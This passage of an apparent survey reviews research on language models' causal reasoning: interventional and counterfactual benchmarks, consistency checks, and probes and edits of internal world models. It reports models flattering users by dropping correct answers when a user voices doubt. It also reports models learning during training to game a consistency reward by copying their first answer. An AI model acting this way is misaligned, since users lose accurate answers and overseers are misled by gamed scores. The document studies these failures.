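The newer models are clearly better, but the comparison with GPT-4 isn't entirely fair, because the newer models were told how to solve the problem. The gain from splitting the prompt suggests that they had the right procedure but had trouble carrying it all out at once. Some models had a similar problem with the Tower of Hanoi.

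### Updating a graph after an intervention

Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, removed the arithmetic. Their prompts describe a causal graph with two or three variables, such as "altitude causes temperature", and state that someone has set one of the variables from outside. The model then has to answer whether one variable still causes a change in another. For example, altitude no longer affects the temperature if someone sets the temperature with a heater, but it still does if someone changes the altitude instead.

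To separate this ability from recalled facts, the researchers used three kinds of variable names. Some graphs used random letters. Others included a real cause and its effect from the Tübingen pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The rest used shuffled pairs, such as "age causes temperature". A model that relied on recalled facts should do worst on the real pairs when the intervention removes an arrow for a causal link it learned in training.

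With the simplest graph, GPT-4 answered correctly in all 15 trials with each kind of name. GPT-4o was right in 15 trials with letters, 14 with real pairs and 11 with shuffled pairs, and GPT-4-turbo in 14, 12 and 11. An answer counted as correct only if the model also described the original graph correctly, so some of the errors may have come from not accepting that age causes temperature.

Kasetty and colleagues also checked whether models were just repeating the stated graph, which would give the right answer whenever the intervention changed nothing. The GPT-4 models did about as well when the intervention removed the relation in question as when it didn't. GPT-3.5 did much worse overall, and Llama 2 often scored below 60 percent.

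The variable names still had some influence on accuracy. In one graph, a common cause affected two other variables, and the intervention set that cause, which removed no arrows. GPT-4-turbo was right 96 percent of the time when the variables were letters, but only 62 percent with real pairs and 73 percent with shuffled pairs. With real pairs, the prompt might say that age causes both altitude and temperature without mentioning that altitude affects temperature. GPT-4-turbo may have relied on facts about mountains from its training instead of the stated graph, much as belief bias affects other deductions.

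The results with random letters are probably the clearest evidence in these experiments that language models can deduce answers from causal premises. The models couldn't answer by recalling facts, because there are none about whether "z" causes "b". The results don't show that models can find the premises themselves, because the prompt supplied every arrow in the causal model.

### Accepting too much or too little

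Outside closed tests, people usually describe a situation without listing the causal arrows, and they may question the answer they get. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tests language models in this setting with CausalT3, a set of 454 short stories, each followed by a causal claim. One story says that patients who take a certain drug die more often, but that doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. The claim that the drug raises the death rate is flawed because the severity of the patients' illness is a confounder. In another, someone strikes a match and it lights, and the claim that striking it caused the flame is valid.

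Chang separately measures how often models accept valid claims and how often they reject flawed ones. The table shows the percentages for the simplest group of stories.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Flawed claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 96 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku was good at spotting bad arguments, but it also rejected most of the good ones. It called the claim about the match "an oversimplification" because the flame also needed oxygen. By that standard, almost nothing would count as a cause. The match wouldn't have lit without the strike, which is normally enough to call the strike a cause.

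Chang assigns this group to rung one, association, but whether striking a match caused a flame is a causal question. The results therefore show how readily models make causal claims, not how well they reason about association.

### What happens when a user pushes back

Chang then put the models under two kinds of pressure, using 304 stories about interventions. In the first, the user said that the conclusion seemed obvious and that colleagues agreed. This had almost no effect on most models. In the second, the user waited for an answer, then said "I suspect your answer may not be accurate" and asked the model to think again, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows how the models responded to the second kind of pressure, in percent.

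| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 87 | 21 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 85 | 13 | 65 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98 | 62 | 38 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 27 | 75 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82 | 21 | 76 | 5 |

A user's doubt can be a good reason to check an answer, but it adds nothing to the story, so it shouldn't change which claims follow from the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up three-quarters of its correct answers. It also corrected all its mistakes, but there were only about ten, and with two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right. GPT-5.2 was much better at telling which answers to change. GPT-3.5 started with the lowest score and ended with the highest, so high initial accuracy doesn't guarantee steadiness under pressure.

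All these models are now old, and the percentages probably don't describe current ones. The method still matters, because a single accuracy score would not have shown that Sonnet judged 97 percent of the claims correctly and then abandoned most of those judgements when a user expressed doubt.

Chang also reports that GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4-Turbo on counterfactual claims because it nearly always answered that the outcome depended on missing information. This finding is hard to assess. One part of the paper puts the share of such answers at 92 percent, but the breakdown of GPT-5.2's errors is inconsistent with that figure. Such answers are also sometimes correct. If we know only that Alice pressed a button and a light came on, we can't tell whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it, and CausalT3 counts "conditional" as the right answer. But the paper presents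 the same answer as a failure in a nearly identical story about Bob and a machine that beeped.

Some mistakes came after the causal reasoning. A model might write that illness confounded the comparison but still label the claim valid. Chang's remedy is to have a second model, which isn't given the correct answer, check whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning and request another attempt if it doesn't. This made GPT-5.2 hedge less, but it wasn't enough for GPT-3.5, which often failed to produce a consistent argument even after several attempts. The check also can't detect a wrong causal graph if the model reasons consistently from it.

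## Tests of counterfactual reasoning

A program secretly picks a whole number r from 2 to 8, and we enter a number x. If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and x × r otherwise. We enter 10 and get −4. What would we have got if we had entered 20?

Since r − 10 = −4, r must have been 6, so entering 20 would have given 20 × 6 = 120. This reasoning follows the steps of abduction, action and prediction. If we had never seen the first run, we could give only the rung-two answer, which is that entering 20 gives 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160, each equally likely.

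The program comes from *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025). A language model might run it correctly when given r, but still get the counterfactual wrong by skipping the first step. For example, it might assume that r is 3 and answer 23. But if r had been 3, the first run would have returned −7.

A true rung-three test therefore needs an observed case, hidden circumstances that we can learn about from that case, a change, and a prediction that keeps those circumstances fixed. The answer must also depend on those circumstances. If we asked only whether entering 20 would have returned more than 20, the answer would be yes for every possible r, and a model could get it right without using the first run.

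Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many tests described as counterfactual only change a premise, such as adding in base 9, where there is no earlier case to learn from. They similarly criticize *CounterBench* (2025), a set of 1,200 formal questions, because its questions give full information about the causal graph. Models score near chance on it, which shows that a test can be hard without requiring abduction. When a question states everything relevant, the rung-two and rung-three answers are the same, as they were for the fragile lamp, so a correct answer can't show that a model can do more than rung two requires.

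### Hiding one number

Everyday language often leaves it unclear what is hidden, so researchers prefer code or, as in *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), a synthetic task. Vashishtha and colleagues used programs and school-style word problems. In one problem, Ravi orders 6 catering trays for an office lunch at $68 each, with a 14 percent discount on the food. Each tray also has a service fee, whose amount isn't given. The total is $353.88, and the task is to work out how much 11 trays would have cost.

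Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount, so the fees came to $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 after the discount plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. A model that left out the fee would answer $643.28. The researchers paired each problem with an "interventional" version that states the fee, so that the model only has to calculate forwards. They also varied the hidden amount in every problem and replaced any problem whose answer stayed the same.

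The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the word problems.

| Model | Hidden amount stated | Hidden amount not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |

Models did worse on the programs. Reasoning models were almost always right when the prompt included the hidden value. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini got 76 percent of short programs right and 74 percent of programs with loops, but 42 percent of programs with three hidden values. GPT-4o got 4 percent of the programs with loops right.

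Some of these questions have several correct answers. Suppose our program showed only the last digit of its result, and we entered 20 and saw a 0. Then r could have been 5, 6, 7 or 8, and if we had entered 21, the last digit would have been 5, 6, 7 or 8. To get full marks, a model had to list all the possible answers and no others.

That requirement makes the comparison harder to interpret. A model that is given r has to run the program only once, but a model that isn't has to find every value of r that fits and run the program for each. It might recognize that it needs r but make a mistake in finding it, or miss one of the values. One of the failed solutions in the paper recognized that r was missing but set it to 3 because the problem "otherwise would be too complex to solve". The gap is good evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable at working backwards, which counterfactuals often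 require, but weaker evidence that they confused counterfactuals with interventions.

### What carries over after training

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models in two ways, using only short programs with if-else branches. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when its list of answers was exactly right. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered exactly right.

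| Training | Short branches | Long branches | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Fine-tuning helped most with programs like the training examples. It helped only a little when there were three hidden values, and it didn't help with loops or word problems. Reinforcement learning improved scores on every kind of program and on the word problems, although the model had trained only on code. It brought the 7B model roughly level with a model ten times its size on programs with loops and those with three hidden values, though a score of 8 percent on loops is still far from a general ability.

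To see why, the researchers had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning for planning (whether it followed the three steps in order) and execution (whether the calculations were right). Larger models calculated better but didn't plan better. On unfamiliar programs, the fine-tuned models often stopped following the three steps, while those trained by reinforcement learning followed them but made arithmetic mistakes.

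The planning grades should be read with some caution, because the instructions told o4-mini to count trying every possible r as poor planning. Trying them all is a sound way to do abduction when r has only seven possible values, and we could have found that r was 6 this way. It becomes impractical only when there are too many values to try.

### When counterfactuals are no harder than interventions

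A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did almost equally well on intervention and counterfactual questions. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested it on structural causal models written as short programs with up to ten variables. With nonsense names, GPT-5.5 answered 45.0 percent of intervention questions and 44.4 percent of counterfactual questions correctly. With medical names, it answered 61.3 and 60.4 percent correctly.

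These scores are low partly because the model had to predict every variable, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. GPT-5.5 does much better on yes-or-no questions. Clarke and colleagues found that it got 94.7 percent of their new CLadder questions right.

Astorga and colleagues marked counterfactual answers more leniently, so the lack of a gap doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 has mastered abduction. When several outcomes fitted the observation, they accepted any one of them, so in our last-digit example a model could answer just "5" and get full marks. The observation can also reveal part of the answer, because anything the change doesn't affect stays as it was. These advantages may explain why, with nonsense names, a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on such programs scored 43.5 percent on counterfactuals but only 34.9 percent on interventions.

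*Caliper* (2026) found another way the usual order of difficulty can reverse. When it replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with anonymous ones, the average accuracy of five models fell by 7.6 points on intervention questions but only 2.7 points on counterfactual ones. The models seem to have relied less on familiar words when answering the counterfactual questions. Rung-three scores depend heavily on how researchers wrote and marked the questions, so we can't compare them directly with rung-two scores from a different test.

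### Comparing a total effect with its parts

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) does this with a story about a party where the host gives each guest some candies. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7. Other guests are happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine's.

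Suppose Celine's happiness depends on Xinyu's in 50 percent of all ways of handing out the candies, meaning that Celine would be happy if Xinyu was and unhappy otherwise. Suppose Yasmin's happiness depends on Celine's in 40 percent of all ways. If each guest's candies are independent of the others', the total effect has to equal the product of these two effects, so Yasmin's happiness depends on Xinyu's in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of all ways.

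The researchers did not show the models this formula. They told each model how many candies each guest got and asked whether a particular guest was happy, then asked again on the assumption that, say, Xinyu was happy regardless. They repeated this for many candy counts, calculated the percentages from the yes-or-no answers, and did the multiplication themselves. The story had a second bottleneck, Daphne, so they had three products to compare with the total.

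For each quantity, the researchers made 1,000 estimates per model. They counted a model's reasoning as valid if at least 90 percent of the estimates were within 10 percent of the true value. A model could be one of four types of reasoner, depending on whether its answers were right and whether they agreed with one another.

| | Products agree with the model's total | Products disagree with it |
|---|---|---|
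| Products are right | o1 | GPT-4o with worked examples (nearly) |
| Products are wrong | no model | GPT-4o without worked examples, Phi-3 and four Llama models |

OpenAI's o1 was the only model whose answers were both right and consistent. GPT-4o with worked examples got the products right more than 95 percent of the time on average, but none of its 1,000 estimates of the total effect was close enough. It could work out effects over short stretches of the story but not over the whole chain from Xinyu to Yasmin. Its reasoning sometimes left out a guest who affected another, and sometimes stopped partway along the chain without explanation. For most models, errors grew with the number of guests between cause and effect, but o1's did not.

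No model gave answers that were wrong but consistent with each other, though this is possible. A model that treated each person's happiness as independent of everyone else's would put the total effect and every product at zero, so its answers would agree perfectly.

Maasch and colleagues present the story, a single simple problem, as a demonstration of their method. It also falls short of a full rung-three test. The prompt states how many candies everyone got, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer. And because one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy, the percentage they measured equals an average effect, which an experiment could reveal. That percentage and the average effect would be very different for the save-or-kill drug, where the average effect is zero but every patient's survival depends on the treatment. The study shows that o1 could trace effects through a chain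 of causes, and that a model can judge the individual links correctly and still misjudge the effect across the whole chain.

### Changing a fact and changing it back

A consistency check can work even when nobody knows the right answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called *double counterfactual consistency*. Suppose a pack of pens costs $3 and a model works out that four packs cost $12. The model then changes the price to $5 and answers $20. Finally, it changes the price back to $3 and answers again. This is the original question, so the answer should again be $12.

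The tests covered six fairly small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The models made up the changes themselves after seeing a few examples. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. On CruxEval, a set of questions about short Python functions, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Accuracy and consistency were both low on a set of competition mathematics problems.

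Lin and colleagues suspect that models had memorised much of GSM8K, which would let them answer the original questions without being able to handle changes. That is plausible, but a model also has to invent a sensible change and describe how to undo it, and many failures happened at those steps. Phi-4, for instance, sometimes reversed its own change incorrectly, and a small Llama model repeated the change when it was supposed to remove it. A model may therefore have reasoned soundly to its first answer even when its third was wrong.

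The check can also improve answers. A program can discard each attempt in which the first and last answers differ and have the model try again until they match, which takes about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy for most of the models on GSM8K problems with an added condition, but it was less reliable elsewhere. On Python problems with an altered piece of text, it helped the Llama models but hurt the others. On problems with irrelevant details, the Qwen models did worse when the prompt included worked examples, apparently because the examples disrupted their usual self-checking, but they improved when the prompt contained only instructions.

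A model that answers all three questions correctly must be consistent, because the first and last have the same answer, but a consistent model hasn't necessarily answered all three correctly. It could say $12 each time because it ignored both changes, make the same multiplication mistake at the start and the end, or copy its first answer, which is still in its context. The check doesn't include the middle answer, which is the only one about a changed situation.

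When the researchers rewarded models for consistency, they found that a model could learn simply to copy its first answer as its last, so they had to stop the training early. They suggest hiding the first answer from the model when it answers the last question, which would prevent copying but not the other mistakes.

The pen problem has no hidden circumstances either, so it tests whether a model can apply and undo an intervention. To make it a rung-three test, we could leave out the price and say that one customer paid $12 for four packs. The model would then have to infer the price before working out that seven packs would have cost that customer $21.

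### Scoring answers about worlds that never existed

Researchers can calculate the right answer to a counterfactual question about a program or word problem because they wrote the rules, but nobody can calculate the answer to a question like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Several very different answers may be reasonable.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions from sources including Quora and an alternate-history forum. They graded the explanation instead of the conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke each response into causal links and checked whether the text clearly supported each one. It also graded the response on points specific to the question, such as whether it stuck to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. The final score, out of 100, was the average of the two parts.

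GPT-5.5 scored highest (64.6), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.3). The most common problem in weak responses was a missing or unsupported causal step. Many also reverted to real-world facts, for example by assuming something the premise made impossible. GPT-5.5 did this in 14.5 percent of its weak responses, while the other five models did it in 30 to 39 percent of theirs.

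These scores measure how coherent a response is more than whether it is true. A clear, detailed story about a world without smartphones could get full marks for its causal links even if every link was false, since the grader checked them against the response, not the world. The question-specific marks partly make up for this. Human raters' scores correlated well with the automatic ones (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans), but humans can't observe the alternative world either. OpenAI made both the grader and the top-scoring model, which may also matter.

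Published research offers a more objective standard for some questions. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) compares models' answers about the effects of policies with the findings of peer-reviewed studies. Models did badly when the true answer was counterintuitive, which resembles belief bias. But those studies usually estimate a policy's average effect, a rung-two quantity, and they may have been in the models' training data.

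People are hard to compare with models on any of these tests, because the researchers measured the models against calculated answers, published findings or graders' criteria. We don't know whether a historian would score above 64.6 on the what-if questions, and without paper, most people would probably struggle to find three hidden values in a program. The closest comparison comes from CLadder, where GPT-5.5 scored higher than the human expert but answered a different set of questions, which came from all three rungs and had known shortcuts.

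## Evidence from inside trained models

A system can be right almost all the time without any model of the game it is playing. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns, on a board 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and doesn't track the discs would choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

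Harder questions can rule out particular shortcuts, but different mechanisms can still produce the same answers, so researchers also look inside the network. As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to use these activations to predict a particular fact, such as the colour of a piece on a game board. If its predictions are accurate for new inputs, the activations contain that information.

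A network may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. A barometer's needle carries information about the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. This moves from rung one of Pearl's hierarchy, association, to rung two, intervention.

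### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't show the colours on the board, because a disc may change colour many times after a player puts it down.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, encoded as arbitrary symbols, and was never given the board or the rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this result, because a model trained without any games that began with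 one particular opening move, of the four possible, still chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of activations, was wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the best layer, but about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, so most of this information came from training.

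Next, they edited the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example black instead of white. Changing a square changes which moves are legal. In 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors under the rules for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the edits had done nothing. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network couldn't have seen those boards' legal moves in training, so it must work out legal moves from something that functions as a board.

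The linear probe did badly because it was used to read whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it reads whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

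The network's internal board represents the state of a game, not causes themselves. But to keep the board up to date, the network has to compute how each move changes the discs already on it.

### A robot's unseen positions

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested whether a model trained on code learns what programs do. The programs were written in a simple language for steering a robot around an 8×8 grid, with instructions to move, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five starting grids and the final grids a program produced from them, followed by the program itself. The examples never showed the grids in between. The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks.

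As the network wrote each instruction, probes predicted from its internal state where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most complex probe scored 82.3 percent. In the second half of training, probe scores and the network's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

However, the probe itself might have computed the robot's positions. Even if the activations held only the starting grids and the instructions so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to run the program, because it is trained on the right answers. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the activations and changing what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, then trained new probes to read those positions from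 the old activations. If the activations held only the grids and instructions, the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the real ones.

The table shows the probes' scores in percent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

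Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so the activations must contain something about what the instructions really do. But the most complex probe still scored 76.1 percent with meanings the network had never encountered. Much of its original score could have come from the probe itself, so only the difference between the two scores is clear evidence about the network.

Jin and Rinard (2024) accepted in a follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing*, that their first comparison didn't meet all the conditions for a fair one. One condition is that the alternative meanings must be at least as easy to learn as the real ones. Under a stricter comparison, some of the probes' accuracy still came from the network, but the amount bore little relation to their raw accuracy. For states at program stages shown in the training examples, the more complex probes were right about 48 to 51 percent of the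 time, and 12 to 15 percentage points of that came from the network. For states at stages the examples had never shown, accuracy was higher, at 52 to 58 percent, but the network contributed only 4 to 7 points.

These experiments rule out that the probe alone computes the robot's position, but they don't show that the network uses that position to choose the next instruction. To show that, the researchers would have had to edit the activations, as Li and colleagues did.

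In early experiments, the weights of a network trained to predict the next values in a set of time series seemed to show which series Granger-caused which. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) found that a plain linear model did as well or better, so the result is weak evidence of what such networks learn.

### Training on text from known causal models

To test whether a network can learn causal models from text, researchers can invent the models and write the text themselves. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, did this with 59,049 small SCMs. Each has four variables, V₁ to V₄. The value of each variable is the sum of a random outside factor, a constant, and the earlier variables multiplied by weights. The constants and weights can be −1, 0 or 1. One SCM might include this equation:

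V₂ ← U₂ + V₁ − 1

The training text contained two kinds of string in a made-up language. A data string gave an arbitrary four-letter code for an SCM, zero to two interventions, and the resulting values of all four variables. An inference string gave the code, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answers. The text never included the equations. For 1,000 of the SCMs, it contained only data strings.

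The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, trained only to predict the next token. On counterfactual questions about the 1,000 held-out SCMs, its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always answering with the overall average. Its error on the other SCMs was 0.017. Numbers in the text were rounded to the nearest 0.1, so the answers were almost perfect.

The network can't have memorised the held-out answers, because they weren't in its training text. In the final version of the paper, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have discovered the structure of those SCMs from the data strings and combined it with a method for answering counterfactuals that it had learned from the other SCMs.

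This refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict can't get beyond association, but it doesn't show that a network can climb from rung one to rung three unaided. The text labelled interventions as interventions for every SCM and included worked counterfactual answers for 58,049 of them. The SCMs were also all very similar, with variables always in the same causal order, no hidden common causes, and additive outside factors. Anyone who knew these restrictions could work out an SCM's equations from enough data and then answer any counterfactual about it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary text describes interventions too, as when Alice eats a cake in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to see whether it will make her larger or smaller.

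The researchers also looked for the SCMs inside the network. After the network had processed a four-letter code, they used linear probes to predict the ten constants and weights of the SCM that the code identified. In the best layer for each number, the probes were right between 50 and 100 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Since the network's answers were almost perfect, it may store some of these numbers in a form that a linear probe can't read well.

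Finally, the researchers edited the network's activations for an SCM in which V₁ had no direct effect on V₂. After the edit, the probe decoded the weight of that effect as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to match an SCM in which V₁ does affect V₂. This is more directly relevant to causal inference than flipping an Othello disc, because the edit changed a causal relation. But the short version of the paper gives only one example, and the edit was in a layer where the probe usually decoded that weight incorrectly. Li and colleagues' 2,000 test cases are stronger evidence that a network uses the information a probe decodes.

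### Counterfactuals learned from examples in the prompt

The networks in *Counterfactual reasoning* had to work out a new equation from each prompt. In the main task, the equation had the form y = βx + u, where u is an outside factor that differs from case to case. Each prompt gave the network (x, y) pairs, then a pointer to one of them and a different value of x. The network had to predict what y would have been in that case if x had taken the different value. For instance, suppose the pairs show that β is 3, and in one case x was 2 and y was 7. Then u must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 16.

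All the training sequences ended with the correct counterfactual answer, so the networks had many examples of rung-three questions. The test used new sequences from the same source. Given enough pairs, a GPT-2-type transformer came close to the smallest possible error. Three older types of network also learned the task, though less accurately. Transformers also learned versions in which the equation was nonlinear or the outside factor was multiplied instead of added. They did better when their training sequences were more varied, even on test sequences drawn from a different distribution.

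A network doesn't have to represent u to get these answers. It could start with the observed 7 and add 3 for each unit of change in x, which gives 7 + 3 × (5 − 2) = 16. The paper proves that, for a broad class of equations, counterfactual answers can be calculated directly from observed values in this way. Correct answers therefore don't show that the network performs abduction as a separate step.

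The researchers trained versions of a transformer with parts missing to find out which parts matter. Without *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a sequence, the network learned nothing, which was inevitable because it had no access to the earlier pairs. Networks with only attention layers did learn the task, and spreading the same number of attention units over more layers helped. These results are more informative, because they suggest that the network solves the task by copying and combining values in several stages. But the researchers didn't edit any activations to confirm this, and the older networks did the task without this kind of attention.

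### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks that give good directions have learned a coherent map. They trained transformers on routes between intersections in Manhattan, taken from taxi-ride data. Each route listed a start, a destination and then the turns, such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes when street lengths varied, as if by traffic, and a third from random walks.

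All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there on. The researchers checked whether the networks treated such routes alike. They also tested detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the results in percent.

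| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Score for treating same place alike | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across much of Manhattan. Occasional slips can't explain this, because when they added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

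The first two networks show why a good probe result isn't enough to establish that a network has an accurate map. Their activations usually contained the right intersection, but when one turn in ten was a detour, they failed on nearly all their trips, though an accurate map would have let them find another route.

The random-walk network did much better, probably because its training data included all sorts of turns, whereas shortest routes never show how to recover from a wrong one. The difference is like that between hospital records, in which doctors choose treatments for a reason, and a randomised trial. The random-walk network also had far more data than the first network, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the second network had ten times as many routes as the first and did no better.

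The same pattern appeared with Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The first treated different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and it played almost perfectly when forced to change moves. The second did badly on both tests, although the two had scored similarly on standard tests.

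They also gave language models simple puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 21 percent for consistency. GPT-4 is now old, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to small networks trained on routes and games.

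### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity, which also covers situations that Kepler's rules do not. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as the difference between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

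Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets and their suns in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

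Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network predicted forces poorly, though a few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law when they used a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

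The test may have been partly unfair. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contained little information about the planet's mass. But a network that had learned gravity should at least have predicted a weaker force at greater distances, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

Different built-in assumptions might help. Vafa and colleagues note that another kind of neural network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. Xia and colleagues' networks also needed to be given a causal graph.

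In the same study, the researchers tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse than the other at telling different boards apart. Some other types of network scored better on the first measure after Othello training, but not on the second.

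The researchers found that networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense because the correct prediction is the same for all such boards, so training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish between them.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' edits, which showed that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether similar networks build on such a board when they learn a new task, and found that they often don't. Othello-GPT has a world model if that only means a representation that mirrors its subject and on which the system's success depends. The evidence is much weaker if a world model must also help the system with new questions.

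### Causes inside a network and causes in the world

Every neural network is a causal system, because changing its activations can change its output, but it doesn't necessarily represent causes in the world. Suppose we train a network on the sailor's log to predict storms from the barometer's needle. Editing the activations that record the needle's position will change the forecast, so those activations cause the forecast. But the network has no representation of whether moving a real needle would cause a storm.

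Researchers use Pearl's language both for structure inside a network and for what the network represents about causes outside it, so the two are easy to confuse. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), for example, interprets the attention in GPT models as a set of SCMs that describe how tokens are related, with different SCMs for each sequence of tokens. A network could have such a structure while processing a sentence about air pressure and still be wrong about what air pressure does. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit is better evidence about causes outside the network because it changed a number representing one variable's effect on another, and the answers about those variables changed accordingly.

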